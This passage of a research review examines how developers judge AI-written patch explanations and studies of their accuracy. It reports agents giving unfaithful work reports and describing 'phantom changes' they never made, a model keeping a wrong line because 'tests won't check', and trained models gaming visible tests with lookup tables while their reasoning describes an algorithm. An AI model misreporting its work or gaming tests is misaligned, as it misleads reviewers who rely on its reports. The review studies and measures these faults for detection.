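But none of the comments argued that an assertion was right, and there was no bug to diagnose, so the experiment provides little evidence about rationales, which can give a reviewer a cause that isn't visible in the code. It used small, self-contained functions and comments from GPT-3.5, an old model. The model's age matters less than usual because the researchers sorted the comments by hand into known types, and a newer model can also leave something out.

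The results also count against relying on executable evidence that nobody has checked. A reviewer's approval of a test written by a repair tool is weak evidence that the test is right. Neither general programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

### Trust and agreement in code review

In May 2025, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues asked 34 people to accept or reject nine changes to a public collection of Python algorithms. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports the results. About half of the participants worked as software developers, and the rest included students. For each change, GPT-4o recommended acceptance or rejection. The participants saw three changes at each level of explanation:

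- With no explanation, they saw only the recommendation.
- With a moderate explanation, they also saw a list of review comments averaging 320 words.
- With a full explanation, they saw the comments and highlighted code as well. Pointing at a highlight opened a further explanation of the evidence and reasoning behind a comment. These averaged another 473 words per change.

After each set of three, participants filled in a trust questionnaire.

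| Level of explanation | Trust (out of 5) | Agreed with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 66.67% (68 of 102) | 164 seconds |
| Moderate | 3.77 | 89.22% (91 of 102) | 148 seconds |
| Full | 3.99 | 77.45% (79 of 102) | 166 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, two of the differences were significant. Participants trusted the AI more with full explanations than with none, and they agreed with it more often with moderate explanations than with none. The drop in agreement from moderate to full explanations was not significant (corrected p = 0.063). The differences in time weren't significant either.

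Gao and colleagues suggest that a full explanation gives people more to question, so they trust the tool more but follow it less. The written reasons fit this idea, since only people with full explanations disagreed with the AI's reasoning or expressed doubt about it. One of them thought the AI's argument contradicted its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change.

The AI's recommendation matched the project's real decision on all nine changes, so by that standard it was never wrong, and this result doesn't show that full explanations protect people from bad advice. The participant who found a contradiction and overruled the AI therefore departed from what the maintainers had done. If disagreement in this experiment reflected careful thought, that thought made people less accurate by the same standard.

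The experiment included no bad advice, so the agreement rates show only how often people followed good advice. Their response to bad advice could reverse the ranking. Suppose that the AI is right 60% of the time and that people follow good advice as often as they did here. Suppose also, using invented rates, that they follow 80% of bad advice with moderate explanations and 40% with full ones. Their accuracy would then be about 61% with moderate explanations and 70% with full ones, although agreement would still be higher with moderate explanations.

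A maintainer's decision is also an imperfect measure of correctness. Maintainers can close a sound pull request because it duplicates another one, or merge a change that later proves faulty. Much of the AI's feedback concerned naming, documentation and formatting, which matter in code review but don't show whether a patch removes a bug.

The program that shuffled the changes also had a fault that paired some of them with certain levels of explanation more often than others. Gao and colleagues disclose this and can't rule out that some of the differences between conditions came from the changes themselves. With only nine changes, pairing a few easy ones too often with one level of explanation could skew the results.

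An earlier experiment, reported in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020), found no effect on trust from adding a comment at the top of repaired code. In the experiment, 51 programmers who knew C reviewed five pieces of repaired code. Some saw repairs by humans, and others saw repairs by GenProg, an early tool that fixes a program by copying, deleting and replacing its statements until the tests pass. In each group, only some participants saw the comment.

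Participants trusted the human repairs more than GenProg's and were more willing to reuse them. The statistical tables in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* show no significant effect of comments on perceived trustworthiness, willingness to rely on whoever made the repair, or willingness to reuse the code. Comments also didn't stop willingness to rely from falling as participants saw more repairs. Participants who reviewed GenProg's repairs made 81 negative remarks about their transparency and 10 positive ones, so a comment at the top evidently didn't make the repairs clear.

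The four groups had about 13 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also could not show whether their trust was deserved. But Alarcon and colleagues summarise their earlier study, which changed only the comments in working code and found that poor comments made people trust the code less. Bad text had a clearer effect than good text in both this work and the assertion experiment, though in the assertion experiment it made people more confident instead of more wary.

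### Understanding a patch and judging it

In the oldest experiment, *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (2012), Fry, Landau and Weimer tested whether text helps people understand a machine-made patch. The study predates language-model repair. The researchers took patches generated by GenProg and added comments written by a program-analysis tool. The tool worked out the conditions under which each statement runs before and after the patch, and turned the differences into sentences of the form "When calling A(), if X, do Y instead of Z". The comments described what the patch did, and the researchers deliberately left out why.

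The researchers recruited 157 people and kept the 102 whose answers met a minimum standard. Each participant read 23 code extracts of 50 lines each and answered a question about each one, such as what value a variable has on a given line or what must be true for the program to reach that line. The code was the original faulty version, a version patched by a human, or a version patched by a machine, with or without the comments.

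Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the kinds of patch, but the time people took to reach a correct answer did. Compared with the original code, they took 10.6% less time on machine-generated patches with comments and 20.9% more time on human-written patches that had stayed in the project. The difference between the two was significant (p < 0.048).

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because human and machine patches also differ in their code. The human patches had text too, since Fry and colleagues inserted the developers' commit messages as comments where these existed. So the comparison may partly show that a sentence describing conditions and effects is more useful than an ordinary commit message for answering questions about conditions and effects. The comments sometimes came close to giving the answer.

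One example shows how little this has to do with judging whether a patch is right. A PHP function for comparing two strings sometimes ignored the end of the longer one. The developers fixed it by removing three lines from the function, while GenProg changed a helper function that trims strings. The helper had shortened a string once for each matching character at its end, but after the patch it shortened every string exactly once, whatever the characters were. The patch also left in a loop that no longer did anything.

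This is strange behavior for a trimming function, and a reviewer should question it. But the patch passed the test for the bug and 8,471 others, so the study counted it as functionally correct. Participants answered questions about this patch 6.05% more accurately than questions about the original code, and questions about the developers' patch 0.25% less accurately. A comment can help a reviewer understand exactly what a patch does without leading them to question whether that behavior is right.

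### Security fixes

Research on how people review AI-generated security fixes is recent, and no trial published by December 2026 appears to have shown reviewers both correct and incorrect security patches, with and without explanations. Two studies from 2026 address closely related questions.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), the larger experiment, analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Participants read a short description of each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs and compared two patches for it, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rated how well they understood each patch and what they thought it achieved, then chose one, making 372 choices in total.

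People tended to choose the patch whose fix they understood better. For each extra point of understanding on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a patch were about 2.5 times higher. Belief that the patch preserved the program's existing behaviour had a similar effect (2.6), and belief that it removed the vulnerability had a somewhat smaller one (2.1). The sample of professionals was too small to show whether these patterns held for them.

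According to the paper's abstract, participants favour patches that "clearly explain how the vulnerability was fixed", but this is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The patches came with no rationale, and their only explanatory text was 4 to 11 code comments each. When participants gave reasons for their choices, 36% of answers mentioned how easy the code was to understand, but only 7.8% mentioned more or better comments. Participants wanted a fix they could understand, and they seem to have understood it mostly from the code itself.

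The researchers had also checked that both patches in each pair worked, so the results show which patches people preferred, not whether they could tell a working patch from a broken one. But if understanding a fix makes people more likely to choose it, an explanation that gives a false sense of understanding could make them choose a bad one. The assertion experiment found a rise in confidence of that kind.

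After each choice between two patches, Iannone and colleagues told participants that a human had written one of them, although language models had written both. They found signs that participants switched towards the patch labelled as human-written, even though the label gave no information about the vulnerability. Some participants admitted to this bias, but most didn't mention the label in their comments. Alarcon and colleagues also found more trust in human repairs, but their participants saw different code from each source, so differences in the code could explain that result.

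The other study tests whether people repair vulnerabilities better with a language model's help. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with 60 freelance developers and reports a pilot with eight doctoral students. Each student repaired two vulnerabilities in Python programs with an AI assistant and two without. The students could run a visible set of tests as often as they liked. When they submitted their code, hidden tests checked other ways of exploiting the same weakness. A "fake fix" passes the visible functional tests but fails a security test.

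The researchers expected people with the assistant to submit more fake fixes. In the pilot, two of the 16 submissions made without it were fake fixes, and none of the 16 made with it were. Eight of the assisted submissions passed all the security tests, compared with seven of the others, and the assisted students finished about two minutes sooner on average. These results are not strong evidence either way, because one or two different submissions would change the overall pattern.

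The hidden tests are an improvement on asking people whether an explanation helped. But even the full trial won't isolate the effect of explanations, because the assistant can also diagnose the bug and write the patch, and any difference in the assisted group's results could come from any of the three. Comparing an assistant that supplies only code with one that supplies the same code and a rationale would show whether the explanation itself helps.

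### Why the results differ

The experiments vary so much in task and outcome that some of their apparent conflicts disappear when they stand side by side.

| Study | Participants and task | What the researchers varied | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang, Chen and colleagues | 20 people judged patches for 12 bugs | AutoSD's explanation or none | Accuracy rose on 7 bugs and fell on 2 | About five judgments per bug in each condition |
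| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers judged assertions | Four kinds of comment or none | No overall gain; gaps in comments did harm | No bug to diagnose, and comments gave no reasons |
| Gao and colleagues | 34 people accepted or rejected code changes | Full, moderate or no explanation | Trust highest with full, agreement with moderate | The AI's advice always matched the real decision |
| Alarcon and colleagues | 51 programmers rated repaired code | Comment or none, and human or machine repair | No significant effect of comments on trust or reuse | Small groups and no measure of accuracy |
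| Fry and colleagues | 102 people answered questions about code | Kind of patch, and comments on machine patches | Similar accuracy, with time saved | Nobody judged whether a patch was right |
| Iannone and colleagues | 93 people chose between security patches | Position of patches and stated author | Choices followed understanding | No wrong patches and no separate explanations |
| Biolo and colleagues | 8 students repaired vulnerabilities | AI assistant or none | No significant difference | Pilot only, and explanations not isolated |

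Findings on whether more explanation is better appear to conflict because they concern different outcomes. In the code-review experiment, full explanations ranked first for trust and second for agreement, but neither measure shows how reviewers respond to wrong advice. The effect on time depended on the task. Comments saved people time when they had to work out what a patch did, but slowed them down when they had to compare an assertion with both its comment and the function's description.

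Differences in design may explain why explanations raised trust in one experiment but not in another. Gao and colleagues showed every participant all three levels of explanation, so participants could tell when a recommendation lacked one. In the GenProg experiment, each participant saw code either with comments or without them, and so couldn't compare the two. Gao and colleagues also tested a much stronger treatment, with several hundred words of explanation linked to particular lines of code, while the GenProg experiment used a comment at the top of a file.

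The results on accuracy are harder to reconcile. AutoSD's explanations seemed to help people judge patches, while comments didn't help people judge assertions, most likely because the explanations contained information that the comments lacked. AutoSD's explanations reported values that the reader could otherwise get only by running the program, and they recorded which guesses had failed. An exact comment, by definition, has the same meaning as the assertion beside it, so a careful reader learns nothing from it. This difference would also explain why an unhelpful explanation from AutoSD could improve a judgment while an incomplete comment could make one worse, since readers could see the gaps in AutoSD's log but not in the comment.

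But the two studies also differed in task, participants and size, and the smaller one found the benefit. Small studies produce large effects by chance more often than large ones, so AutoSD's gain could shrink or disappear in a repeat with more people.

The research is far from settling whether explanations make wrong patches easier to accept, because the experiments are too small. With 20 judgments of wrong patches in each condition, as in the AutoSD study, an effect must be very large, such as a rise in acceptance from 30% to 70%, for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% with the same reliability would take about 170 judgments of wrong patches in each condition, and more if each person contributed several. Gao and colleagues propose a suitable design for future work, which crosses three levels of explanation with correct and flawed recommendations.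 Detecting the same rise with that design would take at least 500 judgments of flawed recommendations alone, more than the 306 judgments in their whole experiment.

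## Explanations that are wrong about the bug or the fix

The largest count of wrong explanations comes from the benchmark that Nguyen Tung and colleagues published in October 2026. They collected 1,756 explanations from three repair tools, and their annotators judged 1,217 (69.3%) to be incorrect.

### A benchmark of 1,756 explanations

Two annotators with three to five years' experience in programming and program repair independently judged each explanation. They could see the faulty program, the bug report, the failing tests, the developer's fix and the tool's own patch. If they disagreed or one was unsure, a more experienced annotator joined the discussion. Agreement between the original two annotators was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed.

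| Repair tool | Language model | Explanations | Incorrect | Incorrect on Defects4J | Incorrect on other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 431 | 87.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 57.1% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B | 614 | 70.7% | 79.4% | 63.4% |

The last two columns give a rough check on memorisation, since the fixes for Defects4J bugs have been public for years. ThinkRepair and ReInFix explained those bugs no better than newer ones, so any fixes their models had memorised don't seem to have improved the explanations. However, the comparison includes only 62 explanations of newer bugs from ThinkRepair and 41 from ReInFix.

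CodeLlama 13B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and both are far behind the models developers use now, so the 69.3% is not an estimate for current tools. Nguyen Tung and colleagues also don't mention removing patches that failed the tests. Most tools discard those patches before a reviewer sees them, and patches based on a wrong diagnosis probably fail more often, so even in 2024 a smaller share of the explanations that reviewers saw would probably have been wrong.

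### Wrong explanations and wrong patches

Nguyen Tung and colleagues argue that an incorrect explanation is a sign of a bad patch. Their paper and its supplement don't report how often incorrect explanations came with correct patches, or how often correct explanations came with incorrect patches, and the claim can't be tested without both figures. The labels may also be biased towards the claim, because the annotators saw the tool's patch beside the developer's fix. Noticing that a patch was wrong may have made them less willing to accept its explanation.

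The closest evidence comes from newer models. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models, released between December 2025 and September 2026, on 100 real programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The researchers examined each model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it works, rather than a finished explanation. They used another language model to split this text into 76,537 claims about the task, such as what a function returns, and to check each claim against the original code and documentation. After correcting for false alarms found in a hand-checked sample, they estimated that at least 9.6% of the claims were wrong.

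The chain of thought contained at least one wrong claim in 205 of the 212 runs that produced a test-passing patch (96.7%) and in 186 of the 188 runs that produced a failing patch (98.9%). Finding a wrong claim therefore raises the odds that the patch fails by only about 2%.

Most wrong claims did no harm, either because the agent later corrected itself or because the patch didn't depend on the claim. For example, in a task on the web browser qutebrowser, one model wrote that every entry in a list used an automatically generated name. An existing entry did not, but the entry the model had to add did, so the patch handled it correctly.

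Two of the researchers examined the 188 failing patches by hand and traced 127 of them to at least one wrong claim that the patch depended on. In a task on the forum software NodeBB, the model had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It considered whether the check should be case-sensitive and settled on "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. The benchmark's tests didn't check for this.

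The researchers found no such claim behind the other 61 failing patches. In one of these, the model wrote a new file by hand in diff format and gave its length as 77 lines when it had 81, so the submitted file lost its ending and the program wouldn't build. Trying to build the program would have revealed the error immediately, but reading the model's account of the task would not have.

So Nguyen Tung and colleagues' argument is right about errors that the patch relies on, but much weaker for errors in general. ThinkRepair's explanation of the Jackson bug made essentially one claim, which the patch depended on. The chains of thought contained an average of 191 claims per run, most of which would never appear in a rationale. An error in a three-sentence rationale is therefore probably a much worse sign for the patch than an error somewhere in a chain of thought.

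Only 11.3% of the wrong claims that the researchers confirmed by hand referred to the wrong thing, such as a function that doesn't exist. More than half named the right thing but misstated what it does. A reviewer who searches the project for every name in a rationale will therefore find nearly all of them, and may then trust a false account of how they behave. The models were wrong less often about what the task required (5.5% of claims) than about how the existing code worked (13.5%) or whether a proposed fix would work (14.7%).

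*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) examined whether better explanations lead to better repairs. The study had three inexpensive models explain why 12 programs failed, using 93 combinations of evidence such as the code, the failing test and the error message. Each explanation got a score out of six, based partly on automatic checks and partly on a judge model's verdicts. The same model then tried to fix the bug, with or without the explanation. A fix passed if the test that had exposed the bug now succeeded. The table shows the results when the explanation prompts combined three kinds of evidence.

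| Model | Fixes that passed, no explanation | With the lowest-scoring quarter of explanations | With the highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |

For two of the three models, a poor explanation was worse than none. This fits 1Password's finding that a plausible but wrong suggestion in the prompt led to fewer complete fixes. But each figure for repairs without an explanation comes from only 36 attempts, so the drop from 50.0% to 34.1% could be partly chance. Bug difficulty may also explain some of the gap between good and poor explanations, because the researchers ranked the explanations of all 12 bugs together, and an easy bug tends to get both a good explanation and a good fix.

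For DeepSeek-V3.2, adding the code or the failing test to a prompt raised the explanation's score by about one point out of six, while adding the function's documentation comment lowered it by about half a point.

### Why the error rates differ so much

Other researchers have found much lower error rates, partly because they counted different things. In the 2023 paper *Evaluating Explanations for Software Patches Generated by Large Language Models*, Sobania, Geiger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain patches that an older repair tool had produced for 30 Defects4J bugs. Averaged over the categories they graded, 84% of the explanations were correct and 54% were complete in at least one of three runs.

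A developer normally sees one explanation, not the best of three. Given the 84% best-of-three result, a single run's chance of being correct was probably between 46%, if the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, and 84%, if all three always gave the same result. GPT-3.5 was also explaining a finished patch from another tool, so it didn't have to find the fix itself.

Yoshida and colleagues had GPT-5 repair 18 quantum programs, using four prompts with different amounts of evidence. Of the 72 explanations they graded, 51 were right about the cause, 51 about the position and 28 about the change. More evidence didn't improve GPT-5's explanations of the cause. It identified the cause correctly for 14 programs with the simplest prompt, which contained the code and written descriptions of the bug and the intended behaviour, and for 12 with the fullest. These grades don't show how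 often a wrong explanation came with a working patch, because the repair rate covers all five attempts and the grades cover only the first.

Developers who use coding agents often read work reports, messages describing what the agent did and found. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 of these reports from real sessions in public projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%). They call a claim "unfaithful" if the agent's own records don't support it, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

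Many of these claims concern what the agent did, such as whether it finished the task, rather than why the code failed. A separate collection contains 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 42 (12.4%) were faulty technical explanations. In 25 of those 42, the agent presented a cause as established without evidence that distinguished it from other possible causes.

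In one of these cases, an app played no sound. The preliminary assessment was that one audio component might not be receiving any data. In its report, the agent turned this possibility into a statement that the component produced a silent stream. A later test that bypassed the component restored the sound, but it also bypassed several others, so any of them could have been at fault. A patch based on that test could work even if its explanation gave an unproven cause.

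| Source | Model | What the researchers judged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen Tung and colleagues | CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o | A whole explanation | 69.3% |
| Sobania and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | An explanation of another tool's patch, best of three | 16% |
| Yoshida and colleagues | GPT-5 | The stated cause | 29% |
| Yang and colleagues | Coding agents in real use | A whole work report | 37.2% |
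| Wang, Huang and colleagues | Four open-weight models | A single claim in a chain of thought | At least 9.6% |

A low error rate per claim can still produce a high error rate per explanation. If each claim independently had a 9.6% chance of being wrong, an explanation with five claims would have a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and one with ten claims would have a 64% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower these figures. Even so, the table does not show a steady improvement from 69.3% to 9.6%.

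In both model families that Wang, Huang and colleagues tested, the newer model solved more tasks than its predecessor but produced more wrong claims, 60% more in one family and 130% more in the other. This was mostly because the newer models produced about twice as many claims in total.

### Questioning the model about its own explanation

Labelling the benchmark took 178 hours and relied on the developers' fixes, which a reviewer of a new bug doesn't have. Nguyen Tung and colleagues therefore built MetaReJ, a program that looks for wrong explanations without being given the right answer. It works somewhat like an oral exam in which the examiner changes the problem slightly and checks whether the student's answers stay consistent.

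1. MetaReJ rewrites the faulty program in many ways. Some rewrites keep its behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and produce equivalent variants with the same bug. Others change its behaviour, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and produce non-equivalent variants with a different bug.
2. It runs the tests on every variant. An equivalent variant must fail the same tests as the original program, and a non-equivalent variant must fail different ones. From those that qualify, MetaReJ picks five of each kind, chosen to be unlike one another.
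3. It shows the repair tool's model the original program, the original patch and one variant, and asks how to fix the variant. The answer is a follow-up explanation. MetaReJ repeats this for all ten variants.
4. It asks the same model whether each follow-up explanation applies to the original program. The model should answer "yes" for equivalent variants and "no" for non-equivalent ones.
5. It gives each answer 0 points if it is the expected one, 1 point if it is the opposite and half a point if the model is not sure. The average of the ten is the violation score. If the score is above 0.5, MetaReJ labels the original explanation incorrect.

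With *e* wrong answers on the equivalent variants, *n* on the non-equivalent variants and *u* answers of "not sure", the violation score is

(*e* + *n* + *u*/2) / 10

A model that always answered "yes" would be right on the five equivalent variants and wrong on the other five, and score exactly 0.5. A model that always answered "no" would get the same score. Because the score has to exceed 0.5, MetaReJ would accept the explanation in both cases, even though the answers contained no information about it.

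In the Jackson example, one equivalent variant rewrites the method as nested `if`/`else` blocks. One non-equivalent variant changes the first condition from `_inputStart >= 0` to `_inputStart > 0`, so the method no longer recognises text that starts at position zero of the shared buffer. ThinkRepair's model diagnosed the equivalent variant the same way as the original program, but answered that this diagnosis did not apply to the original. It gave a different diagnosis for the non-equivalent variant and answered that this one did apply to the original. MetaReJ expected the opposite answer in both cases, and the violation score was 1. ReInFix's model gave the expected answers and scored 0.

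ThinkRepair's model was right to reject its repeated diagnosis, because returning a single segment was never the fault. MetaReJ detected only that the model had contradicted itself and could not determine that the rejection was correct.

### How much a warning is worth

Nguyen Tung and colleagues measured MetaReJ's precision, the share of flagged explanations that are incorrect, and its recall, the share of incorrect explanations that it flags. They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all the right and wrong verdicts into one number. An MCC of 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance, and 1 means every verdict is right. The last column in the table is calculated from their published rates.

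| Repair tool | Incorrect explanations | Precision | Recall | MCC | Unflagged explanations that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 72% |
| ReInFix | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 42% |
| MORepair | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 50% |

The high precision is less impressive given that 69.3% of the explanations were incorrect, so a program that flagged every explanation would have a precision of 0.69. DrHall, one of the rival methods in the comparison, flagged nearly all of ThinkRepair's explanations and had a precision of 0.87, but its MCC was slightly below zero.

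MetaReJ's highest precision, 0.96 for ThinkRepair, is its smallest improvement over flagging everything, at only about 8 percentage points. Its 0.88 for ReInFix is 31 points better than flagging everything. The 0.91 reported for MORepair looks too high, because the published recall and false-alarm rate imply about 0.86.

MetaReJ still beat every other method the researchers tried. Its MCC for MORepair's explanations was more than four times the next best, but the next best was only 0.09. By the scale in the paper's supplement, two of MetaReJ's three MCC values count as weak correlations.

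The explanations that MetaReJ didn't flag may matter more to a reviewer. Between 42% and 72% of them were still wrong, so the lack of a flag is no reason to trust an explanation.

If better models gave fewer wrong explanations, a larger share of MetaReJ's warnings would be false alarms. Suppose 10% of a current tool's explanations are wrong and MetaReJ performs as it did on ReInFix, catching half of the wrong explanations and wrongly flagging 9% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, it would flag 50 wrong ones and 81 right ones, so only 38% of its warnings would be justified.

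### When the model defends its mistake

MetaReJ most often misses an incorrect explanation because the model repeats the same mistake. With Lang-12, the random-string bug, ThinkRepair's model gave the same wrong diagnosis for an equivalent variant and answered that it applied to the original program. For a non-equivalent variant that left out the condition the model had blamed, the model gave a new diagnosis and correctly answered that it did not apply to the original. Both answers were expected, so neither added to the violation score, and MetaReJ accepted the explanation.

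The test may encourage this, because each prompt for a follow-up explanation includes the original patch and tells the model to "defend your original repair decision". A model that follows this instruction will tend to repeat a wrong diagnosis. Nguyen Tung and colleagues include the patch because the model might otherwise offer an unrelated diagnosis, and a contradiction would then not be evidence about the original.

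The method also assumes that a model able to write a correct explanation can answer the easier questions about it. This was mostly true on the benchmark, where the average violation score was 0.10 for correct explanations and 0.73 for incorrect ones. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) offers some support. It reports that five models usually recognised a wrong repair instruction when asked to evaluate it, yet made more errors when they had to write code under the same instruction. If models can judge better than they write, asking them to judge their own explanations should expose some mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that also affects their judging.

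When a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, performed the fourth step of deciding whether the follow-up explanations applied, MCC fell for all three tools, to between 0.25 and 0.36. Picking the variants at random instead of choosing dissimilar ones had an even larger effect, lowering MCC to 0.04 for ThinkRepair, 0.26 for ReInFix and 0.15 for MORepair.

### Model judges and work records

A simpler approach is to have a language model read the explanation and grade it. Porbeck and colleagues compared three model judges with 12 people, most of them graduate students in computer science, on 24 explanations. The researchers concluded that the judges were reliable on whether an explanation identified the problem, gave a clear causal chain and suggested a useful next step. The judges usually agreed with the people, but a judge that approved everything would have agreed just as often, because most of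 the explanations were good.

| Criterion | Agreement of the three judges with people | Agreement if a judge always answered "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 82–90% | 91% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 71–77% | 78% |
| Suggests a useful next step | 85–90% | 90% |
| Is brief enough | 57–59% | 58% |

No judge beat the "always pass" strategy on any of the first three criteria, and one judge passed every explanation on the third. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the judges can recognise a bad explanation, as a reviewer would need them to. A fair test would need many more bad explanations.

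Model judges of patches are also less reliable on unclear cases. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google had a model write a marking guide for each bug. A person checked the guide, and a model then used it to judge the patches. On patches where all three human raters agreed, the judge's kappa with them was 0.75. With the patches they disagreed on included, kappa fell to 0.57, and about a third of the patches the judge approved were invalid according to the human labels.

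A judge can do better if it has evidence to check the text against. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which compares each claim in an agent's work report with the commands the agent ran and the results it received. On claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector had a precision of 91% and a recall of 87%. GPT-6 Astra, the model FaithDetector uses, had a precision of 79% and a recall of 60% when it was given the same records and simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

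Going by the published rates, only about a fifth of the claims were false or unsupported, so flagging everything would have given a precision of about 20%. By that standard, 91% is a much stronger result than MetaReJ's. But FaithDetector runs on a far newer model, and many of its claims are easier to settle. A record of commands can show whether the agent ran the tests, but it may not have enough evidence to show why a program failed. The detector also uses categories that the same researchers developed and used in their annotations, so the detector and the annotations may share some mistakes.

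### Reasons that didn't lead to the patch

Even an accurate explanation may not reflect how the model reached its patch. The evidence on this from coding tasks is less direct, because nobody can simply look up a model's real reasons.

Wang, Huang and colleagues compared models' chains of thought with the edits the models made. They found defects in edits that the written reasoning didn't account for, either because it never discussed them or because the edits contradicted it.

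Wang, Huang and colleagues also tried to show that wrong claims cause defects. Just before an agent submitted its patch, they sent it a message that corrected one wrong claim and asked it to revise the patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%). They take this as confirmation of a causal link, but the correction and the request to revise could have helped the agent find the defect even if the wrong claim had played no part in the original edit. A stronger test would correct the claim when it first appears and see whether the agent still writes the faulty code. The researchers avoided this because the new patch might differ too much from the old one to compare them.

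In other cases, the chain of thought contains a reason that a finished explanation would probably leave out. One model kept a line that wrongly made a new array method appear when a program looped over an array, because "tests won't check". A reviewer who saw that remark would check the line immediately. Reviewers can't see most commercial models' chain of thought, so they see only the text written for them.

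The models in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* followed instructions they could identify as wrong. If asked afterwards to assess its patch, such a model might explain the bug correctly even though that explanation had no influence on the code it wrote.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures the problem more directly. The researchers train small models to repair code and reward them for passing tests whose expected answers the models can see. A model can cheat by writing a lookup table, which stores the expected answer for each test input instead of computing it. The researchers count how often models do this, and how often the model's reasoning also contains the lookup code. If the reasoning discusses an algorithm but the submitted code is a lookup table, the stated reasons can't be the real reasons for the patch.

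## Commit messages and pull request descriptions that do not match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used a program to roughly compare the descriptions and diffs of 23,247 closed pull requests that five coding agents had opened in public GitHub projects. They found a high level of mismatch in 406 (1.7%), with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The pull requests come from a collection published in 2025, so the results reflect agents from that period.

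### Scoring a description

Gong and colleagues gave each request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. File type measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. Task type measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". A pull request that scores below 0.61 counts as a high mismatch.

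Suppose an agent repairs the array-copying function that overflows when one array is too short. Its description reads, "Stops the copy at the end of the shorter array and adds a regression test." The diff changes one line of source code and no test file. The paper gives the weights but not the rule for calculating each part, so the part scores here are invented. The description is about the right length (0.9) and sounds like a bug fix (1.0). It implies changes to two kinds of file and only one changed, so the file-type score is 0.5:

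0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.77

The request passes even though the test doesn't exist. With a file-type score of 0, the total would be 0.57 and the request would count as a mismatch. The 0.61 threshold is lenient in general. If the other two parts are perfect, a zero for scope or task type still leaves a total of 0.70, and the file-type score has to fall below 0.025 to bring the total under the threshold.

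Suppose the agent adds the condition `index<3` instead and leaves the test out of its description. The claim about the shorter array is false, but the score rises to 0.97 because a source file changed and the text has the right length and vocabulary. The formula does not compare the description with what the code does.

### Why 1.7% is not the true rate

Two annotators labelled 600 of the pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. The score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548 against those labels. These rates are consistent with the score flagging 31 requests, 23 of them misaligned, and missing 19 misaligned requests.

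One way to correct the 1.7% is to apply these rates to all 406 flagged requests. About 301 would be real mismatches, and since the score finds only 54.8% of mismatches, the total would be about 550, or 2.4% of all requests. But the 54.8% overstates recall, because flagged requests make up about 5% of the labelled sample and only 1.7% of the full set. Another way is to use the 569 unflagged requests in the sample, of which 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If that share held for every unflagged request, the true rate across all requests would be about 4.6%. This may be too high, because the sample probably also overrepresents requests that scored just above the threshold.

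Both estimates leave out partial mismatches, which Gong and colleagues counted as aligned when they measured the rate. They later labelled 374 more flagged pull requests, bringing the total to 974, and found partial or full mismatches in 432 of them. At most 374 of those mismatches could have come from the added requests, so at least 58 of the original 600 (9.7%) had some mismatch.

### Missing changes, missing mentions and placeholder text

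The most common type among the 432 mismatches was a description that claimed changes the agent never made, which Gong and colleagues call "phantom changes". These accounted for 45.4% of all mismatches and 53.5% of those in bug fixes. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text.

The mix of mismatches varied by agent. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, while understated scope made up 52.8% of Cursor's. These shares partly reflect how the researchers found their examples. They took most of the pull requests from those the score had flagged, so the sample over-represents faults that the score can detect, such as a description that is too short or mentions a test file that didn't change.

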